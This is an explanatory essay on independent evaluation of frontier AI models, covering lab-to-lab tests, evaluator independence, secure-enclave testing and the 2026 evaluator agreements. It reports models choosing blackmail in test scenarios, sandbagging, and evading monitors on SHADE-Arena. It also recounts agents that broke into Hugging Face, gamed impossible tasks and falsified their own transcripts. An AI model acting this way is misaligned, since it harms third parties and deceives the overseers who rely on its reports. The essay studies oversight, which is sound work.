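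Now suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another. Alder and Birch have been writing soft reports, and each knows that one blunt report would end the arrangement permanently. A company that writes a blunt report gains 3 points now, but it can then expect 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.5 further rounds at −2 each, which cancels the gain. If the chance of another round is higher than 60%, both companies do better by staying soft, and the public learns about neither flaw. A regular programme of mutual tests, which Carlini and others hope for, would therefore give the two companies more reason to protect each other than a single exchange does.

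Outside checking weakens this incentive. Suppose other researchers can rerun the tests, so that a writer who produces a soft report loses 1 point per round in expected embarrassment. Leniency then benefits the writer only if the chance of another round is at least 80%. If the loss is 2 points or more, leniency never benefits the writer.

The companies were fairly blunt about each other's models in their 2025 reports. Anthropic published examples of GPT-4.1 giving advice on weaponising anthrax, and OpenAI reported that Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The companies were also fair to each other in places where they could have taken advantage. OpenAI's staff read many of the conversations by hand and concluded that errors by the automatic grader caused most of Claude's apparent deficit on one jailbreak test.

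But blunt criticism did the companies little harm that summer. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports appeared, and it answered several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in the new model. Anthropic likewise reported progress on misuse with Claude Opus 4.1. A company would find it harder to accept a damaging report on a model it planned to launch the following week. The companies also showed each other their results before publication, which was a sensible way to prevent misunderstandings, but readers can't tell whether it softened the reports.

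### Scoring a rival on a home-made test

A developer can also test a rival's models without an exchange, as long as the rival's terms of sale allow it. In 2025 Anthropic built a set of fictional scenarios called Agentic Misalignment, in which a model has a motive to blackmail someone or leak confidential documents. It published results for OpenAI's models alongside results for its own. The blackmail figures for o3 and o4-mini in the table come from this test.

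One objection is that the developer that builds the tests also chooses the scenarios. Anthropic wrote these with Claude's known faults in mind, so they could easily miss faults peculiar to OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues accept this, and recommend treating the results as proof that a model will sometimes do such things, rather than as a measure of how badly it behaves compared with other models. That is reasonable, because if o3 blackmails someone in 9% of runs, it can choose blackmail no matter who wrote the scenario.

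The choice of grader is harder to defend. In the 2025 exchange Claude scored both companies' models, usually with their names hidden. This prevents open favouritism, but a grader can still favour the style of answer most familiar to it. OpenAI's grader tended to credit blunt refusals and mark down replies that steered the user towards something harmless, which lowered Claude's scores more than those of OpenAI's own models. Suppose two models each resist 95 of 100 attacks (an invented figure), and the grader wrongly marks 10 of one model's polite refusals as failures. The published scores would be 95% and 85%, though the models were equally safe. Anthropic's results show no sign of crude bias, since Claude gave o3 better marks than it gave Claude models on many measures.

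Test settings can also skew the results. Anthropic used software built for Claude, which made other models type their commands to tools as ordinary text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this in about 6% of conversations. Such a handicap can also make a rival's models look safer. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Claude succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's models, which made Claude look more dangerous. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns, so the test may have understated the danger from those models.

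Anthropic has responded to such objections mainly by publishing its materials, including SHADE-Arena, the Agentic Misalignment scenarios and one of its auditing agents. OpenAI or anyone else can now rerun the tests with different software and a different grader. But developers can also train on published scenarios, so a good score on them gradually becomes weaker evidence. Bowman and colleagues still expect open release to matter more than joint exercises, which take a lot of organising and require staff to learn unfamiliar models.

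A developer can also test a rival's models without ranking them. In another project from 2025, Anthropic and its partners generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles, and ran them on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They looked for scenarios where the models disagreed, because disagreement can reveal gaps in the written rules that developers train models to follow. A rival has less reason to object to a search for such gaps than to a ranking of its models.

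### What would make a rival's test acceptable?

Both companies could agree on the questions, settings and scoring before testing begins. Each could set up the tools for its own model, which would remove the kind of handicap that o3 faced. Both companies' graders could then score every conversation, and people could read the ones on which the graders disagreed, as OpenAI's staff did. These steps would not prevent leniency and might increase it, because each company could veto questions it expected its model to fail. A third party would have to add questions that neither company had seen.

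The third party could also run the tests. Government institutes have some experience of this. Their international network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which analyses them, records separately who designed the tests and who ran the models. After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI suggested that CAISI and AISI were well placed to supply standard testing software. Technical methods that hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester could reduce how much the companies have to trust whoever runs the test.

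Private bodies could do the job too, but their neutrality needs checking. The testing startup Gray Swan publishes scores for many developers, pays for these public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. It has also built 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it scores. Nvidia's models did badly in Gray Swan's published results, so there is no sign of favouritism, but other developers would want to know which tests Nvidia helped to write. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also notes that outside evaluators may make their tests too easy if companies prefer to work with those who do.

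In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Such a body might be neutral between its three founders, but smaller competitors have reason to doubt that it would be neutral towards them. Aidan Gomez, head of the developer Cohere, has argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could let them set rules that protect their lead (InfoCom, *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI*, 2026). Smaller developers would have better reason to accept the body's tests if they had a say in the test questions and could submit models on the same terms as the founders.

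Finally, both sides need the right to publish. In 2025 each company wrote its own report and linked to or cited the other's, so readers could compare the two accounts. A future contract could also fix the publication date in advance. It could give the tested company time to reply, but no power to block or edit the findings. And it could require both companies to list every test they ran, because a company that wants to spare its rival could otherwise leave out a bad result.

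## What makes an outside evaluator independent?

An evaluator with no AI models of its own avoids the main conflict of interest a rival developer would have. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer being evaluated still controls the terms, even when the evaluator takes no fee.

Besides funding, an evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, what it can see, how much time it has, who controls its methods and publications, and what career or social ties it has with the developer. A serious weakness in any of these can make its report misleading.

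### How independence fails

The developer usually selects the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) leaves developers to consider assessors' qualifications and bring them in at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Some discretion is sensible, since a biology lab shouldn't test hacking skills, but it also lets a developer keep hiring evaluators who have been lenient before. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors.

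An evaluator that depends on fees faces a similar pressure, because it wants the next contract. Free computing, early access to models, or a donor who owns shares in the developer can have the same effect. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose all financial relationships, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit.

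Poor access can mislead even an evaluator with no reason to be lenient. If Alder hands over only the logs in which Heron behaved well, an honest evaluator will reach the wrong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, governance records and how a company allocates its computing power. With computing records, auditors could check, for instance, whether a safety team got the resources the company had promised it.

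Short deadlines, such as the four days SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model, tend to favour the developer. Finding a dangerous ability takes work, and an evaluator that runs out of time will usually have to report that it found nothing. Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to the model or the software around it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

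A developer that controls the method can stop an evaluator from investigating awkward subjects. Suppose Alder hires a team to test what its model Heron knows about viruses, and the team notices that Heron lies about the work it has done. If the contract covers only biology, the team may have no right to investigate the lying. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when a problem emerges.

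A developer that reviews a draft before publication can correct errors and protect trade secrets, but it may also soften the findings. The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI raised the same difficulty.

Finally, an evaluator may hope to work for the developer, or have friends who already do. Contracts rarely deal with this kind of influence. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing.

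Outsiders have trouble checking most of this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined twelve evaluation projects, but the contracts were unavailable, so its assessments of access and independence are based on what the projects had made public.

### What a pass is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much an evaluator's leniency matters. Suppose 80% of models are safe. A strict evaluator passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If it passes Heron, the probability that Heron is safe rises from 80% to 95%:

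(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 95%

A lenient evaluator passes 99% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. Its pass raises the probability only to about 83%:

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 83%

The table shows what each evaluator would do with 1,000 models.

| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models passed | 760 of 800 | 792 of 800 |
| Unsafe models passed | 40 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
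| Chance that a passed model is safe | 95% | 83% |
| Chance that a failed model is unsafe | 80% | 83% |

A fail from the lenient evaluator is slightly stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than a fail from the strict one, because the lenient evaluator hardly ever fails a safe model. So it would be a mistake to dismiss a damaging report because its writers are close to the developer, though that closeness is a reason to discount their praise.

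Readers often don't know whether an evaluator is strict or lenient. For a reader who thinks the two are equally likely, a pass should raise the probability of safety to about 89%. Publishing the evaluator's terms would help such a reader, even if the terms stayed the same.

Selection can do as much damage even when every evaluator is strict. If Alder asks three strict evaluators to test Heron and publicises only the passes, an unsafe model has a 49% chance of getting at least one, assuming the evaluators make their mistakes independently. A published pass then also leaves the probability that Heron is safe at about 89%.

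### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Conrad Stosz and colleagues at the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's eight founding members include METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. The European AI Office, the EU body responsible for the most capable general-purpose models, has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

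The founders are well placed to know which terms cause trouble. For example, Kalkar and colleagues cite Stosz and his co-authors on the "razor-thin" deadlines that developers demand. But evaluators who write their own minimum conditions are unlikely to set a minimum they can't meet. Kalkar and colleagues see growing agreement about the conditions evaluators need, but much less thought about which institutions would make developers honour those conditions.

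AEF-1's drafters designed it for outsiders who test a developer's system, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that it fitted some of the twelve projects imperfectly. Because AEF-1 is a minimum, readers also cannot use it to judge how much more confidence one compliant evaluation deserves than another.

Brundage and colleagues try to answer this question with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the company.

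| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
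| AAL-3 | Evidence on the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Risks across the company with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose an attempt to mislead the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

Suppose Alder sells Heron but also uses a more dangerous version inside the company. An AAL-1 auditor could describe Heron accurately and never hear of the other version. An AAL-2 auditor, who looks at the company as a whole, would have a better chance of finding it. Only an AAL-4 auditor could be confident that Alder was not hiding such a version.

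Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI generally. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, so every evaluation relies to some extent on the developer's honesty. An auditor who uses the levels must at least tell readers how much the evaluation relies on it.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and worked under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms they worked under in unusual detail.

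On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their misbehaviour. This was a reasonable question, although it could shift blame away from OpenAI. Many of the benchmark's tasks turned out to be impossible, which pushed agents towards cheating. But METR also cited the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched at once as a factor.

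OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how it planned to fix the problem.

The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the researchers learned about their evidence |
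|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Most of the activity related to the attack was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The set covered the vast majority of the activity |

They received the full archive of the message board late on the last day of the first visit. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, explaining that the full set would take much longer to assemble.

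On their second visit, the researchers measured how much they were missing by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could find the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple keyword search. When the researchers ran their check on this larger collection, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely source.

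The extra data changed the findings. On the third visit, the researchers discovered that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. A report written after the two planned days would have left this out. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying data that made its own incident look worse, but the researchers had no right to demand that data. Even six days was short. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged that fully investigating the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months.

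METR followed its rule of taking no payment, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth of them on the investigation. METR could hardly have done the analysis without them, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). But using the credits meant relying on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the evidence. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often judged the agents in the transcripts too charitably, and could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. The researchers could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too.

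METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, and METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This statement is useful because it tells readers what the evaluators think of the cuts without revealing secrets, though readers still have to take the evaluators' word for it.

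OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Both organisations published on 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not vouch for its claims.

An evaluator can feel pressure to be gentle even when the developer neither pays nor threatens it. METR explains in a footnote that the researchers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

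METR's worry was reasonable, because the public would learn less about the next incident if a harsh report ended all such invitations. But readers can't tell which passages the worry affected, so they can be more confident in the damaging facts METR published than that there were no others.

### Do evaluators and developers think too much alike?

Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation is open to "industry and ideological capture". Many evaluators know the developer's staff, read the same research and worry about the same dangers. They may therefore miss the same things the staff miss, even if nobody pressures them.

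The field is small. METR, AVERI and the AI research group Transluce are all founding members of the forum behind AEF-1, and staff from all three helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of the people proposing the rules may therefore end up conducting the audits. Someone outside this circle might have written different rules, though that doesn't show that these are bad.

The Hugging Face investigation suggests how a shared outlook could affect the choice of questions. Its seven questions suit researchers who study whether AI systems pursue unwanted goals. A Hugging Face customer might have cared more about the extent of the security breach, which was outside the agreed scope. Shared interests are only one possible explanation for the choice. The researchers also had little time, and OpenAI had to agree to the questions.

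An evaluator can share a developer's outlook without being lenient. If both fear an AI catastrophe, they may test for it rigorously and still overlook everyday harms.

It can also make a second opinion less valuable. In the earlier example, a pass from one strict evaluator raised the probability that Heron was safe to 95%. A pass from a second strict evaluator raises it to about 99% if the two make their mistakes independently. If the second evaluator has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the probability stays at 95%.

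The usual reply is that very few people can do this work. Kalkar and colleagues, who are among the critics, accept that the evaluator workforce is still young. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and say the supply of auditors must grow quickly without losing quality. An auditor with no ties to the industry but little technical knowledge would be less independent in another way, because they would have to rely on the developer to explain the evidence. At OpenAI, it took specialists to work out that the first transcripts covered only a minority of the attack.

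The shortage of qualified people is a good reason to use evaluators with ties to the industry, but they needn't make up the whole team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without all the necessary skills form consortia or hire subcontractors. A team could then include a hospital safety officer or a specialist in benefits law, who would ask different questions and leave the technical work to others. Waiting periods between jobs are harder to reconcile with the shortage, because each one temporarily keeps a qualified person out of auditing.

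## How can evaluators see enough without exposing secrets?

Even a well-qualified and independent team needs access to what it is evaluating, and both the team and the developer have secrets to protect. Alder fears that Heron's weights or training methods will leak to a competitor. The evaluator, like a rival developer testing Heron, fears that Alder will train the model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident.

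*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem. It defines a privacy problem as one party needing information that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when this happens in both directions.

In most outside tests, the evaluator can't keep its questions private, because Alder's servers have to read them to answer them. Alder could instead send the evaluator its model's weights, but developers rarely agree to this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026, *Double Blind Evals*) know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark secret.

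Leaked questions can inflate a score. Suppose Heron responds safely to 80% of questions it has never seen, but 300 of the evaluator's 1,000 questions were in its training data. If it responds safely to all 300, it will score 86%. Fear of leaks also limits which questions evaluators are willing to ask. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark whose makers tested OpenAI's o3 only on "semi-private" questions and held back the fully secret ones.

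Developers have good reasons for some of their secrecy. Training data can include users' private information, and a description of a model's safeguards can help people get around them. But Bucknall and colleagues also list less respectable motives. A developer may hide its training data to avoid copyright claims, or hide which version it submitted so that it can sell a different one.

### Levels of access

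Each level of access in the table includes the ones above it.

| What the evaluator can use | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Heron refuses a given set of dangerous requests | Heron lacks the knowledge to answer them |
| Partial internals, such as the probability Heron gives each possible next word | Heron is very unlikely to give a particular dangerous answer | An attacker could not bring out that answer by retraining Heron |
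| Full internals, including the weights | Modest retraining does not bring out a dangerous ability | Alder ran the tests it had promised before release |
| Records and staff | Alder ran those tests and acted on the results | Alder has withheld no relevant record |

Queries cannot show that Heron lacks an ability, because it may refuse to use the ability or may sandbag, meaning deliberately perform badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that prompting did not reliably bring out a sandbagging model's full performance. Training the model on one correct demonstration did, though this sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. A developer can make queries more informative by supplying a version of the model without its safety training, so that the evaluator can measure the model's knowledge separately from its refusals.

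Access to some of a model's internals can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose Heron gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure). A tester who can only send queries needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. A tester who can read Heron's word probabilities could find it in a single attempt. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that outsiders can also use these probabilities to infer how a developer built its model, which gives the developer a reason to hide them.

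### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026 AVERI and Google reported a test designed to protect both sides' secrets. AVERI put its questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, without showing them to Google or receiving the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test, using its own private questions to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

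AVERI's questions came from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. It had kept them in reserve for its AILuminate safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

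1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and the code for its test.
2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a cloud service. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a fingerprint of the software it is running. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer put in the chip, and each side compares it with the fingerprint it expects. Engineers call this check attestation.
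4. Each side sends its material to the enclave through an encrypted connection. It can black out proprietary passages in its code, but only if those passages use nothing except approved operations, such as adding numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave sends the results to whichever party the two have chosen, and then shuts down.

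The fourth step is meant to let AVERI approve code it can't fully read. Google's code contains trade secrets, but the basic operations it is built from do not. If none of those operations can reach the network, the code AVERI can't read has no way to send AVERI's questions out over it.

AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted Gemini's answers and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the questions or answers in either test, and that neither evaluator could see the weights.

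The partners published their method but no safety score. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment for the work, though its policy lets it accept free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

In 2024 Anthropic and AISI ran a much more modest trial of the technique, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Neither had a real secret at stake, whereas both Google and the evaluators did in 2026.

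### How far could AVERI trust the enclave?

An enclave's privacy depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the company that was not supposed to see the questions. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

AVERI could not inspect all the code either, because Google would have had to rebuild parts of its software from open-source components, and the partners judged this too large a task for the project. Some proprietary code therefore ran without the check in the fourth step. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. The operating system's source code is open, however, and its build process has had outside validation.

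Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote on Google's behalf in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". All three also helped write the technical report, but the limits it describes support a weaker claim. The enclave made an accidental leak much less likely than in an ordinary test, but AVERI could not rule out a deliberate one. Using another company's cloud, such as Microsoft's, which hosted the 2024 trial, would have kept Google from being both cloud provider and developer.

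Mistakes in the surrounding software can also break an enclave's protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in another enclave-based system, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have bypassed its privacy protections. A government institute with classified questions would need a similar audit before relying on an enclave.

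The test protected AVERI's questions but did not give it a deeper view of the model. AVERI sent questions and read answers, much as a customer would. Trask and colleagues also present enclaves as a way to run evaluations that need the weights, but this pilot did not include such an evaluation. It used a small model on a single graphics processor, while larger models would need many processors linked by encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the bottleneck, and cite Nvidia's estimate that encryption adds less than 5% to computing. An evaluator with only four or five days before a release would need both the agreements and the review done in advance.

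Customers also need to know that they are using the version AVERI tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes using enclaves to let users check that the model they are using has passed an audit.

When an evaluator keeps its questions secret, the developer can't easily dispute a grade. Anthropic and OpenAI found grading errors in their 2025 exchange by reading the conversations. If AVERI's staff misread a polite refusal, Google would have had trouble spotting the mistake. An evaluator could show the developer the questions its model failed and then stop using them. MLCommons keeps questions in reserve partly so that it can replace old ones.

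The test also couldn't reveal anything about how Google trains its models or responds to warnings. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research proposed in July 2026 that outsiders test intermediate versions of a model, inspect its training data and review how the developer dealt with warning signs. Apollo has tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version acted in line with the automatic grader rather than the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. An evaluator who tested only one of these versions would have missed the increase.

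*Auditor in a box* suggests that an AI model inside an enclave could repeatedly check a company's internal practices. This would let outsiders check sensitive records without reading them, but the model could miss anything the company left out.

### Secure rooms, contracts and legal rights

A developer can instead let evaluators work in a secure room, on its own premises and machines, and control what they take away. METR's visits to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack were similar. Apollo wants developer-controlled machines that limit how much data can leave, so that outsiders can read large amounts of a model's reasoning without taking a copy. A secure room suits records and interviews much better than an enclave. But the developer can see whatever evaluators type into its machines, and by controlling what leaves the room, it can end up controlling what they publish.

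Confidentiality agreements are the most flexible option, since they can cover things that technical safeguards can't, such as what an engineer says in an interview. They also depend most on trust. A developer may promise not to keep an evaluator's questions, then keep them by mistake and train on them without either side noticing. Developers, in turn, need to know that an evaluator can keep their secrets safe. METR had an outside auditor examine its security controls in 2025, which gives developers more evidence than a signed promise.

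Under all these arrangements, the developer can still refuse access. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, partly removes that choice for the companies it covers. Under Article 40, researchers can request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A national regulator decides whether the researchers qualify. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

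A platform can object that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then propose an alternative, which the regulator can accept or reject. The Act gives researchers no general right to examine AI models, though a law on AI evaluation could use the same procedure. A regulator would have to examine any proposed substitute closely. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that artificial data made to resemble real data can mislead auditors, and favors secure access to real, complete data. If Alder offered invented conversation logs in place of real ones, they could lack the incidents an evaluator was looking for.

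### "Insufficient evidence" as a verdict

If an evaluator can only pass or fail a model, a developer may gain by withholding damaging records, since the evaluator may then pass a model it would otherwise have failed. One proposed remedy is to let evaluators publish a third verdict, "insufficient evidence". Financial auditors already do something similar when they can't get the evidence they need and the gap could matter a great deal. They issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which means they decline to say whether the accounts are sound.

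Kalkar and colleagues want every verification record to state what the evaluator did not examine and how this limits the conclusion. That helps careful readers, but a hospital choosing between models may read only the verdict. A separate verdict for evaluations with such gaps would show the hospital that something was left unexamined.

Whether an "insufficient evidence" verdict would stop developers withholding evidence depends on how customers and regulators respond to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pass is worth 10 points to Alder, "insufficient evidence" 4 and a fail 0. If Alder's records are clean, withholding them loses it 6 points, so it will open them unless secrecy is worth more than that. If the records would make Heron fail, withholding them gets Alder 4 points instead of 0. That is less than the 10 it might have got under the old system, but Alder still gains by withholding.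 It stops gaining only if customers and regulators treat "insufficient evidence" as they would a fail, for instance by refusing to use Heron until it passes.

That would be hard on a developer with an honest reason for secrecy, such as a legal duty to protect users' data. The evaluator could soften the effect by giving a separate verdict on each claim and explaining any gap. It might report that Heron's refusals passed, but that it lacked enough evidence to judge whether Alder uses a more dangerous version internally, because Alder had withheld its deployment records. If Alder had also turned down the use of a secure room, the evaluator could say so, and readers would have less reason to accept secrecy as an excuse.

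Evaluators, too, could misuse the verdict to demand more access than they need or to avoid a difficult judgement. Agreeing in advance what evidence each claim requires would make both harder. The evaluator would also need a guaranteed right to publish the verdict and the reason for it. A developer's power to redact, as in the embedding agreements of 2026, could undermine that right.

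## What terms did Anthropic and OpenAI give embedded evaluators in 2026?

In June 2026, METR still needed OpenAI's permission to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model and its unedited reasoning only through the API. By late November, METR had a team inside Anthropic and an agreement to study one of OpenAI's training runs. Both companies had said they would not seek a veto over METR's reports, but they kept the right to cut confidential material.

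### Two pledges, a letter and a one-page accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. Under the pledge, evaluators would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models, meaning whether models act as their developers intend. According to Reuters, Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

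Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would match this. A few days later the company said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings. It also said that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and that labs could protect sensitive information. Neither company had yet explained what would happen when the best evidence for a finding was itself sensitive.

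Evaluators set out their own terms that month in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on minimum conditions. By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. Without that protection, a developer could respond to a bad report by ending the evaluator's access. The letter also covered ownership and payment.

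On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump has called "morally binding". The one-page document included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the Accord contained nothing on how these should do their work. A company could arguably comply by hiring a consultant for a week or by giving a permanent team free access to its offices.

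OpenAI benefited from this vagueness in November, when it announced its agreements with evaluators and cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may well have met its commitments under the Accord, but thinks the choice suggests a retreat from the much stronger pledge.

### The talks over publication

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, so they discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An observer would make it harder for an engineer to speak frankly. A ban on working at two labs would be less damaging if it applied to individuals rather than organisations,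 but a small organisation would still need a separate team for each company.

The fear of leaks had some basis. METR's *Updates* include an August notice of two security incidents at METR that year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a lab about to show METR unreleased models would want to know how METR had responded.

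Anthropic told Reuters that the account of the talks did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies don't rule out considerable company influence, since a company that can remove the evidence for a finding can shape a report without changing its conclusions.

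One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Under the agreement, six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (how Anthropic designs its models) are off limits.

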